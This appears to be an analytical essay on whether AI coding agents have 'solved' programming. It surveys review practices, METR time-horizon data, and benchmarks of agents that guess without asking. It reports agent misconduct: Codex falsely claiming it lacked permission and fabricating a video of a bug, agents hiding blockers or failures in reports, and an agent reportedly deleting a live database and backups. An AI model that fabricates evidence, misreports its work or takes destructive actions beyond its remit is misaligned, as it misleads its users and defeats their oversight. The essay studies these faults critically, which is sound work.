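By the summer of 2026, people were regularly declaring that coding was solved. Alex Ewerlöf (2026) disagrees in *Coding is NOT solved*, writing as someone who keeps software running. He adopted coding agents early and has built his own harness.

Agents have made software much cheaper to create, but he says most of the money goes on maintaining it, securing it, keeping it reliable and scaling it to more users. He also distrusts the agent loop, because it runs until most errors are "solved or hidden", and models sometimes cheat. In his experience, people who don't read the output are the most confident in it.

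Ewerlöf accepts that nobody strictly has to read the code in four kinds of software: personal tools, proofs of concept, throwaway automation whose results are easy to check, and cyberweapons. Mistakes matter little in the first three, and in the fourth the attacker intends the risk to fall on someone else. For everything else, he thinks the time spent on understanding code should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. The potential harm depends on the industry, the number of users, whether a failure can spread to other parts of the system, and how soon someone would notice it.

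Finally, he argues that a person has to answer for what a model does, because a court can't fine or imprison the model, and that "you cannot be responsible for what you don't understand."

Karpathy's camera dashboard and his map fall within Ewerlöf's first category, so the two men disagree less than the title suggests. The cost argument is also incomplete. If most of the money goes to maintenance, an agent that is good at maintenance would save more than one that only writes new programs, and Tobias Lütke's work on the twenty-year-old Liquid was maintenance. The argument therefore depends on Ewerlöf's further claim that safe maintenance requires a person who understands the code.

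The argument from accountability alone doesn't establish that. The head of a bank is accountable for payment software he or she has never read, and relies on staff, auditors and tests. Ewerlöf could fairly reply that someone on the staff has read it, whereas there may be nobody who has read the code agents write. That leaves open whether good enough tests could replace that reader.

### Adding a button to an old program

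A small example illustrates Osmani's doubt about shared codebases. Mastykarz (2026), in *“Coding is solved” misses the point*, imagines a mature organization that wants to add a button. Before writing any code, people there have to find out which team owns that part of the system, why nobody has built the button before, what security rules apply and which other systems it will affect. Few of the answers are in the code. On a weekend project, the same person can decide all of them, which is why the same model can seem magical there and merely helpful at work.

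In a comment reproduced in Luu (2026), *There's no point at which turning your brain off will work*, Luke Burton says his team has been converting an existing codebase to Bazel, a tool that builds large programs from their source files. The work has taken months even with agents and needs constant supervision, although it sounds like an ideal task for an agent. The team keeps finding code that behaves oddly for no recorded reason, and a customer may rely on that behavior. At other times, the team carefully preserves something and then learns that nobody uses it any more.

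The months Burton spent show that when agents write a high share of the code on a new project, this predicts little about the share they could write on an old one. Agents didn't necessarily make his job slower, because people working alone would have had to answer the same questions. Tests like Liquid's reduce the difference between new and old projects, but they can't supply reasons that no one wrote down.

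Osmani had softened his position by June, when he said he was more optimistic about agents than ever. He now wrote that how much review a change needs depends on what happens if it breaks, how long the code will be in use and how many people must understand it. Someone building a new program alone, with no users yet, can reasonably rely on tests. Most of Karpathy's projects in 2026 were close to this situation.

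### A video of a bug

In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu describes using Codex in 2025 to find out which change had introduced a bug in a user interface. That part of the program had no tests.

1. Luu gave Codex two dates and asked for the commit between them that had caused the bug. Codex named one from after the second date, which couldn't be right.
2. He objected, and it named one or two others that were obviously wrong, then one that looked plausible.
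3. He asked it to prove or disprove this. Codex replied that it had written a test and confirmed the commit.
4. He asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment, with the full program running. Codex said that it lacked permission, which was false, and offered a video made with Playwright, a tool that operates a browser automatically.
5. The video showed the feature working before the commit and failing after it.
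6. Something still felt wrong to Luu, so he tried both versions by hand. The video was a fabrication. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that produced a fake version of the bug.

Luu remarks that anyone would fire a person who did this, yet he responded by using agents much more. He jokes about the episode, but his reason for not being put off is serious and comes from his first decade of work at the chipmaker Centaur.

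Centaur had about 20 logic designers and 20 test engineers, who did not review code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines ran tests day and night, most generating new random tests and the rest rerunning old ones. Luu says the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. When people tell him that skipping human review is too risky for a product with millions of users, he answers that their own reviewed software ships bugs perhaps a thousand times as often.

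That kind of testing used to take half a floor of computers and a staff of specialists. Agents can now write much of the software it needs. Dennis Snell and Jon Surrell, two programmers who tried Luu's approach, found bugs in their own code with fairly little effort. They also found bugs in the HTML specification and the three main web browsers.

Centaur is a favourable example, though. A processor's manual specifies what each instruction must do, so the result of a random test can be checked against it. Few businesses have such a manual. Centaur also employed a tester for every designer, so it had replaced one form of human attention with another.

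Agents don't yet supply that attention themselves. In *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*, Luu asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write software for the compression format Zstandard. He ran it 80 times under each of about 30 sets of instructions, such as "Use property-based testing", and counted how often the result passed every test in a hidden set. No instruction helped dramatically, and agents with no extra instructions did well above average. Agents told to use a particular technique often wrote their usual tests in a different framework. One feature of the format uses four streams of data, and agents would test it with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up two of them still passed those tests.

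Luu's argument therefore supports relying on tests designed by someone who knows how to test, but not on whatever tests the agent writes. The fake video supports the same conclusion, because Codex had produced both the claim and the evidence for it. Luu caught the lie by running the program himself and didn't need to read its code.

### A requirement nobody thought of

Suppose the web shop, which takes 10% off every order of 100 euros or more, asks an agent to add gift cards. The agent's tests buy a 50-euro card, spend it and check the balance. They pass, as do the old tests for the discount. Then a customer orders a 100-euro gift card and pays 90 euros. She uses it to order cards worth 111 euros, uses those to order more, and carries on:

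value of her cards after *n* orders = 90 / 0.9ⁿ

After eight orders, her 90 euros have become 209. Each feature passes its tests, but nobody had written down that gift cards don't count towards the discount.

Osmani thinks this limits what tests can catch. He gives the example of an item on a web page that turns completely transparent when a user drags it, which nobody would think to forbid. He argues that a more detailed specification doesn't solve the problem, because people discover many requirements only by building and using the software, and a specification that settled everything would amount to writing the program again.

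Human review might not have caught the problem either. The agent may have added gift cards without touching the discount code, so a reviewer who read only the change would never have seen the two rules together. A programmer who knew the whole shop might have spotted the problem at once. A random test might also have caught it by buying and spending cards of every size and checking that no customer ever held more in gift cards than she had paid for. An agent could write that test in minutes, but someone would first have to think of the rule it checks.

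Both sides agree that a person must understand something about the software, but they disagree about whether that person has to understand the code. In *What does it mean to understand what we built?* (2026), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that programmers should try to understand the properties of the finished system instead, such as the rule that a database never shows anyone the results of an unfinished transaction. No single line of code contains such a property. Some failures arise only when all the parts run together, and he considers it generally intractable to predict them by reading. But he concedes that software engineers still lack most of the tools that other engineers use to analyse a whole system, so his argument is stronger as a plan for the future than as a reason to stop reading code today.

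Geoffrey Huntley (2026) argues in *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable* that people no longer need to be able to read software, as long as a model can explain it to them. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, noticed that in Huntley's example the model explains a function in one programming language by translating it into another, so the person still has to read code. An explanation can also be wrong, as Luu's video was, so the reader needs some way to check it against the program.

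A few developers have already stopped reading the code that agents write. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, made "I will not read a line of this code" his starting rule and relies on tests, guardrails and monitoring, though he admits that stopping isn't safe. Only monitoring could catch the gift-card mistake without anyone having foreseen it, because the shop's bookkeeper would eventually see more gift cards in circulation than money received. A shop can survive finding a mistake that way, but not every industry on Ewerlöf's low-tolerance list, which includes aviation and power plants, could.

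## Did coding agents cross a threshold in late 2025?

Karpathy said he switched to agents because the models had changed. In the post that *LLM Coding Notes* preserves, he wrote that they had passed "some kind of threshold of coherence around December 2025". By coherence he probably meant that an agent could keep to one plan through a long job. In a February passage that Willison quotes, he added that the change had happened "specifically this last December" and was not "progress as usual".

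Simon Willison dates the change to November and describes it differently. He wrote on 4 January that models sometimes "get incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line" (Willison, 2026). A programmer would notice the same thing in either case, but if Karpathy is right that progress was not gradual, test scores should have jumped too. On Willison's account, they could have kept rising at their usual rate.

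### Six releases in eleven weeks

| Date in 2025 | Maker | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 12 November | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 19 November | OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| 24 November | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 11 December | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 |

The November dates match posts that Willison (2026) wrote as the models came out, and *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) gives the first date. Some accounts, including Willison's post of 4 January and *November Inflection*, date GPT-5.2's release to November. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026), written a year after the events, lists only GPT-5.1 models among OpenAI's November releases. GPT-5.2 may have contributed to what Karpathy saw in December, but not to any change people saw in November.

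One of these releases, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, addressed coherence. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session fills it. OpenAI trained the model to prune its history when the window is nearly full, keep the most important parts and continue in a fresh window. OpenAI said the model could therefore finish large reorganizations of code that would previously have failed at the limit. That could be a threshold, because a job that overflows the window may fail completely. But Karpathy's notes were mainly about Claude, and Willison pointed out that Claude Code already summarized earlier turns automatically.

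Test scores from those weeks give mixed evidence of a threshold. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source projects, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% and Sonnet 4.5, seven weeks older, scored 77.2%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which asks models to complete tasks by typing commands, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 58.1% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8%. SWE-bench Verified scores may have been too close to their ceiling to show much progress. Terminal-Bench may also depend more on getting many actions right in a row, where small improvements have large effects.

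### Small improvements and long jobs

Suppose a job takes an agent 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it:

chance of finishing = (reliability per step)¹⁰⁰

Suppose also that the web shop's programmer needs 60 minutes to do the job by hand. Writing the request and checking the result takes her 15 minutes. If the agent fails, she spends 30 minutes cleaning up and then does the job herself:

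average time with the agent = 15 + (1 − chance of finishing) × 90 minutes

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing | Average time with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 5% | 101 min |
| 99% | 37% | 72 min |
| 99.7% | 74% | 38 min |
| 99.9% | 90% | 24 min |

Each row has about a third as many errors per step as the row above, so the models in this example improve at a steady rate. But the programmer's best choice changes abruptly, from doing all such jobs by hand with the first two models to giving them all to the agent with the third. Willison says agents went from "often-work to mostly-work" in November, which would fairly describe a rise from 37% to 74%.

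These numbers don't account for real agents repairing mistakes, but they suggest that agents should become worth using at different times for different people. An agent with 99% reliability per step finishes 74% of 30-step jobs, so a programmer with shorter jobs could have switched to agents one model earlier.

Armin Ronacher switched earlier. He recalled in December 2025 that he was already using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off" in June, five months before Opus 4.5 was released (Ronacher, 2025). His experience contradicts Karpathy's statement that coding agents basically didn't work before December, but it fits the view that agents improved gradually and became useful for different people's work at different times.

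### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete 50% of the time.

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an agent attempt each task six times, and people check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

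chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of completing a task when *t* = *h*. If *b* is 1 and the horizon rises from two hours to five, the model's success rate rises from 50% to 71% on two-hour tasks and from 29% to 50% on five-hour tasks.

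Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours. It also doesn't mean that an agent can take over five hours of an employee's work, because METR's human testers start each task with no background, like a new hire, and the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

Most of the following values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January. METR had not yet run every model on the new set.

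| Model | Release | Horizon, old tasks | Horizon, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 2 h 2 min | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 53 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 h |

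The last value is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR corrected a calculation mistake on 3 March, so its January values may be slightly off.

Whether Opus 4.5 was ahead of the trend depends on the set of tasks. On the new tasks, time horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. Extending that trend from GPT-5 gives about 6 hours 20 minutes by late November, and Opus 4.5 fell short of that. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days, which gives a prediction of about 3 hours 40 minutes. Opus 4.5 was well above it. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks runs from under three hours to over twelve, which is consistent with either a jump or no jump.

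Progress had sped up before the autumn. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days in 2025, down from about 185 in 2024. He had thought a sudden jump to eight-hour horizons by then was a serious possibility, but there had been no very large jumps so far that year.

The case for a jump is stronger if we consider what a Claude user would have noticed. On the old tasks, the horizon more than doubled in the eight weeks between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When METR repeated both tests with newer software, the increase was smaller, from 2 hours 44 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. A commenter on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* also sees a slow stretch from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which Opus 4.5 arguably ended. During that stretch, the horizon on the old tasks was doubling about every eight months. Opus 4.5 came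 out five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had a horizon two-thirds longer.

But a larger increase came afterwards. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March this already looked much too low. She doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, if METR's estimates show a jump at all, the case for placing it in February 2026 is at least as strong as the case for December 2025.

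A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models of late 2025 had already passed the 2-to-30-minute range, so the similar difficulty of those tasks can't have created a false jump in November.

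Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's data are therefore a better guide to the speed of progress than to what an agent could do on a given date.

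By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks. Its latest update, published in November, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remains exponential on tasks whose results a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. For example, they designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of these useful.

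The gap between such tests and ordinary work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from real work inside OpenAI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from real work. METR's values are therefore weak evidence about when agents became good enough for a particular programmer's projects.

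### A free month, new projects and practice

Karpathy's circumstances changed along with the models. He told the Sequoia audience that he was on a break in December and thought many other people were too. *November Inflection* makes the same point about people whose jobs had left them too busy to try the new models. The holidays can explain why Karpathy noticed a November model in December. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, Willison published a post about why new models were becoming harder to evaluate, and even he later said that the improvement in agents took a while to become clear.

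A change of projects could produce a jump by itself, because tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty for a model. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed at another third. Karpathy judged agents on nanochat in October, and in December he was making side projects.

If Karpathy's mix of work changed, he could see agents succeed far more often even if the models hadn't improved. Suppose agents succeed at 30% of jobs like nanochat and 85% of jobs like his side projects, and neither rate changes. If his work went from nine in ten jobs being like nanochat to nine in ten being like his side projects, agents' overall success rate would rise from about 36% to about 80%.

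More practice probably also helped Karpathy, who went from feeling behind in late December to giving detailed advice a month later. But he was already using agents daily in October, so practice alone is unlikely to account for so large a change within weeks.

Other programmers' reports make it less likely that Karpathy's circumstances explain everything. The writer and former software executive Paul Ford thought Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. Max Woolf, who had been sceptical of agents, tried to defeat Opus 4.5 and its successors with jobs that would have taken him months. He called them an order of magnitude better at coding than models released only months earlier. These reports are weaker as independent evidence than they look, because Willison collected them under a tag for the November inflection. Ford was also reviving old side projects, and people who noticed no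 change had less reason to write about it.

Willison's own report is more useful because he compared models on his everyday work. Before Opus 4.5, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it didn't clearly save him time. He wrote in *Three LLM inflection points* that the new model's first result was generally right. His experience roughly matches that of the web shop's programmer when the agent passes her break-even point.

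The timing also fits. Opus 4.5 was available for only the last week of November, so Karpathy's ratios for November and December roughly compare his work before and after its release. But they also compare his work before and during his break. The most plausible explanation is that better models made longer jobs worth delegating, and a free month of new projects let him discover this all at once. That supports a threshold in his work, but not his stronger claim that the models themselves improved suddenly rather than gradually.

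### Three turning points in a year

On 24 November 2026, a year after Opus 4.5 came out, Willison published a list of three turning points. The first was November 2025, when coding agents became reliable enough for him to use every day.

He dates the second to June and July 2026, with Claude Fable 5. He found that it could solve a problem by brute force if he gave it a goal and the right tools. While fixing a display glitch in the Safari browser, it built its own way of taking screenshots and a small server to collect information. Later models in this class used five microphones to locate the source of a beep in a room full of boxes to within about 40 centimetres.

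The third came in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and games. In September Willison reassured an audience that designing a fun game still took a human. He then told Claude Opus 5.5 to make his strategy game a lot more fun. It spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

He is undecided about a fourth, Fable 5.2, which seems to him able to build any software he can clearly describe. In a passage reposted on bubbles.town, he has also used the term for April 2026, when the revenue from agents began to show, but that one concerns business and isn't on his list.

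Willison was sure about Fable 5 and unsure about Fable 5.2, but METR judged the models behind them differently. In June METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, yet METR judged it a "roughly on-trend" advance. In November METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2, the model behind Fable 5.2, a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks a computer can check.

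This makes sense if he is noticing when a new kind of work becomes practical for him. Willison had described the November 2025 models as incremental improvements in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026). If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, so several kinds of work could become practical at different times. On this reading, late 2025 was a threshold for everyday coding, and a game designer could reasonably date the threshold for their own work almost a year later. Calling late 2025 *the* threshold would require a reason to think everyday coding matters more than what followed, as it does for Karpathy's claim about his own programming.

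### Testing the old models again

A direct test would give the same coding tasks to models from before the supposed threshold, such as GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, and after it, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The tasks would come from repositories as they stood in October 2025, including nanochat. Researchers would run every model in the same harness, the software around the model, then repeat the test with the harness from October to see how much it contributed. Programmers who didn't know which model had written a change would decide whether to accept it. Some repositories should be private, because newer models may have learned from the later history of public ones.

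The jobs should also vary in length. If the models improved suddenly, later models should beat earlier ones by more than the usual trend predicts, on both short and long jobs. If small improvements were compounding, agents would have become reliable on short jobs months earlier and on the longest jobs only in 2026. If Karpathy's choice of projects explains most of what he saw, both generations of models should do well on jobs like his side projects and badly on nanochat.

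Such a test would leave out the person directing the agent, but METR has tried a method that includes one. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

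The same experiment with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 would keep the project and available time the same, and random assignment would balance people's skill on average. It would also need a model from the summer of 2025 to show whether the autumn's gain was larger than the previous one. Someone would have to run it while the old models are still available. When METR recalculated its horizons in January 2026, it had to leave out some earlier models because the public could no longer use them.

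## Do agents still make wrong assumptions and stay silent about problems?

Agents with longer time horizons finish more jobs, but they can still base the work on a mistaken assumption. In the January notes, which bigwheels copied to Hacker News, Karpathy wrote that agents' most common fault was to "make wrong assumptions on your behalf" and carry on without checking. He added that they don't ask for clarification, point out inconsistencies, present trade-offs or object when they should. He also called them "still a little too sycophantic", or too ready to agree with the user.

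Karpathy had made some of these complaints before. In a 2025 post quoted in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), he wrote that agents "don't ask humans" and "try to one-shot everything".

### Matching payments by email

Karpathy gave the Sequoia audience an example from MenuGen, his app that adds pictures to restaurant menus. Customers log in with a Google account and pay through Stripe, a payment company. Both companies' records contain an email address, so the agent used it to match payments to accounts. Pico (2026) writes in *The Code Worked. The Design Didn't* that the code ran cleanly and matched every payment. A developer who tests an app using the same email address for Google and Stripe would get the same result.

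But suppose a customer logs in with her personal address and pays with her work address.

1. MenuGen creates an account for her under the personal address.
2. Stripe confirms a payment from the work address.
3. MenuGen looks for an account with the work address and finds none. She has paid and gets nothing.

The usual design gives each account a permanent number. The app sends the number along with the payment request and gets it back with the confirmation, so it doesn't matter which address the customer types.

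All of Karpathy's complaints could apply to this one feature, though he reported only the wrong assumption.

| Fault | How it could look in MenuGen |
|---|---|
| Wrong assumption | The agent treats the email address as proof of who paid. |
| No clarification | It doesn't ask whether customers may pay with a different address. |
| Unmentioned inconsistency | The user wants every payment to reach the right account, but the payment record contains no account number. The agent doesn't point this out. |
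| Unmentioned trade-off | Matching by email takes less code, while matching by number is more reliable. The agent picks one without mentioning the other. |
| No objection | The user asks for matching by email, and the agent builds it without a warning. |
| Sycophancy | The agent warns the user, then says the design is fine as soon as the user insists. |

An agent could get over some of these faults and keep others. One that asks good questions may still give in too easily.

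### Why training favours a guess

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards gives a model reward for code that passes a check. Suppose an agent in training has to choose between two designs and has a 30% chance of guessing correctly. If passing is worth 1, guessing gets an average reward of 0.3. If nobody is there to answer questions, stopping to ask gets 0 because unfinished code fails the tests, so guessing gets more reward on average even when its chance of being right is only 1%.

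*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that rewards for completion may teach agents to act when they should hold back. Most coding benchmarks also favor acting, since a lucky guess scores as well as a checked answer.

Trinh and colleagues tried rewarding questions. They trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on tasks with missing information. Each question about a real gap earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated one cost 0.1. At the end the model earned up to one more point, depending on how many of the gaps it had found. Counting only the points per question, asking pays if the chance *p* that the question is relevant satisfies:

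0.3*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > 0.25

After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database queries also improved its questions about software, and vice versa. The test was small, with only 30 held-back tasks of each kind, but it suggests that much of the silence comes from what training rewards and that laboratories can reduce it.

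Sycophancy probably also comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the people who compare answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Someone who doesn't know that matching by email will fail may also see a warning about it as unnecessary. Automatic tests don't correct this, because they usually check whether the code does what the request says, even when the request is a bad idea.

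### Agents with instructions to ask

*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested models on a version of SWE-bench Verified with incomplete task descriptions. The models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones.

HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI published in April 2026, is harder because most of the gaps appear only once the agent starts work. It has 300 tasks, half of them changes to existing software and half database queries. Annotators removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each task. One query asks about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another asks for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

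The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague. A language model plays this part and gives the missing information only if the question is about one of the gaps. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The agent has to resolve every gap to pass. These were the results on the software tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
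|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

OpenAI's models mostly didn't notice that anything was missing, while Claude often did. In 45% of the cases that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

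Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed scores of 77% for Claude Fable 5.2, 65% for GPT-6 Astra, 59% for Claude Opus 5.5, 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. These scores cover both kinds of task and probably also allow three attempts. If they do, and the attempts are independent, Fable 5.2 succeeds on a single attempt between 39% and 77% of the time.

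Changes in the testing may explain part of the rise, since the page's commentary gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 24% and its ranking gives 38%. The scores also exaggerate how much more often agents ask, because one overlooked gap ruins the task. For a task with four independent gaps:

chance of finding all four = (chance of finding each one)⁴

If an agent finds each gap 35% of the time, it finds all four in 1.5% of tasks. At 80% per gap, it finds all four in 41% of tasks, and at 90%, in 66%.

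Even so, agents' failure to ask is the problem on Karpathy's list that has most clearly diminished. Agents have probably also improved at pointing out inconsistencies, since 22% of HiL-Bench's gaps are contradictions. But every agent in HiL-Bench is told that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't find something out, and few programmers include that in their requests.

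### Vague requests

Agents asked much less often in *AM-Bench*, which Huang, Li and colleagues published in October 2026. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with the goal, the context or the rules either ambiguous or missing. They ran each version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

Agents finished the task and obeyed its rules in 76.5% of runs when the instructions were complete, 25% when the goal was ambiguous, and 12.5% when the goal was missing. Across the six incomplete versions of the instructions, agents asked a question in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the four harnesses, and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth, NullClaw.

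Agents did worst when the rules were unclear. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as a ban on reading certain private data, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks but broke the unstated rule in nearly every run. That result is partly unfair, since the agents hadn't been told the rule. But they also broke the rules in more than half of the runs where the instructions mentioned them ambiguously, which gave them a reason to ask. Huang and colleagues found that agents seldom ask when the rules are unclear. This may be because an unclear rule doesn't stop the work, whereas a missing goal often does.

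UnderSpecBench, the benchmark in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tests requests where a wrong guess does damage, such as deleting an old branch of a project when several branches fit the description. Ji and colleagues wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks. When the request named the exact target, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest descriptions, this fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% of those runs agents changed something they should have left alone.

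Agents were about as likely to go ahead when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). The paper describes a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, in which an agent working in a test environment reportedly deleted the live database and its backups.

These percentages don't apply to the best current agents. UnderSpecBench tested mostly small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, and AM-Bench included neither GPT-6 Astra nor any Claude model. Both benchmarks also found that the harness influences an agent's behavior, which probably holds for the best agents too. In UnderSpecBench, the same small OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside Codex and 10.5% inside OpenCode, an open-source harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking. A programmer whose agent never asks anything may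 get more questions by switching harnesses.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, the model fills routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before making consequential decisions. This is roughly the behaviour that was missing in the UnderSpecBench tests. The model scored twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol on HiL-Bench, which supports the claim that it asks better questions. It would take a test like UnderSpecBench to show whether it becomes more careful as the possible damage grows.

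MenuGen's error is harder to fix than most of those in these benchmarks. The researchers knew where the gaps in the benchmark tasks were because they had created them. In MenuGen, the email address looked like a good answer, so the agent had no obvious reason to think anything needed clarifying.

### Obstacles that agents leave out

An agent can also run into a problem, work around it and not mention it. Suppose the web shop's programmer asks for a feature that imports a supplier's new prices from a file, but the file is missing. An agent might invent a few prices, use them to get the import working and report that the feature is finished. The programmer would believe the feature had imported the supplier's real prices.

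In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did in two tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

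Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report in The New Stack that the model is twice as likely to hide coding failures, and notes that the headline omits what the model is being compared with. Without the underlying rates, a doubling could mean going from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions. Karpathy's attempts to fix agents' faults with a few lines in CLAUDE.md had failed in January, but OpenAI could measure which wording worked, and its newer models may also follow standing instructions better. People who use the same models in another harness don't automatically get those instructions, so they may want to write their own.

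The setback came after progress on a similar problem. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, the rate of misleading claims by a model about what it can do fell from 12.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra. An earlier model had also been worse than its predecessor in one respect. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more readily than GPT-5.5 had. Programmers can't assume that a more capable model will have fewer of these faults.

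Failing to report a problem is in some ways worse than failing to ask a question, because a question interrupts the user, while a line in the final report takes only a few seconds to read. Karpathy could see that Claude had dropped states from his map, but Dan Luu discovered that Codex had faked its reproduction of a bug only by running the program. If an import feature works but its prices are invented, users can't tell that from the feature itself.

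### Objections and sycophancy

There is much less evidence on whether agents object when they should. HiL-Bench and AM-Bench measure how agents ask questions, but an agent can ask good questions about a bad plan and then carry it out. In UnderSpecBench, agents refused outright in at most 2.5% of runs, though refusing a job is different from pointing out a flaw in it. OpenAI's table of alignment results for GPT-6 Astra covers computer use, attempts to get around restrictions, and hallucination, but has no score for sycophancy.

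The agent that cut 1,000 lines to 100 at Karpathy's request also doesn't show whether agents agree too readily, because he was right and it should have agreed. A better test would be asking an agent to simplify code that is already as simple as it can safely be.

A test could start with tasks in which the agent has given a correct warning, such as that matching by email will lose payments. In half of them, the user replies with a good reason why the warning doesn't apply, for instance that the app won't let anyone pay with a different address. In the other half, the user only insists. The score would be:

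share of warnings withdrawn after a good reason − share withdrawn after mere insistence

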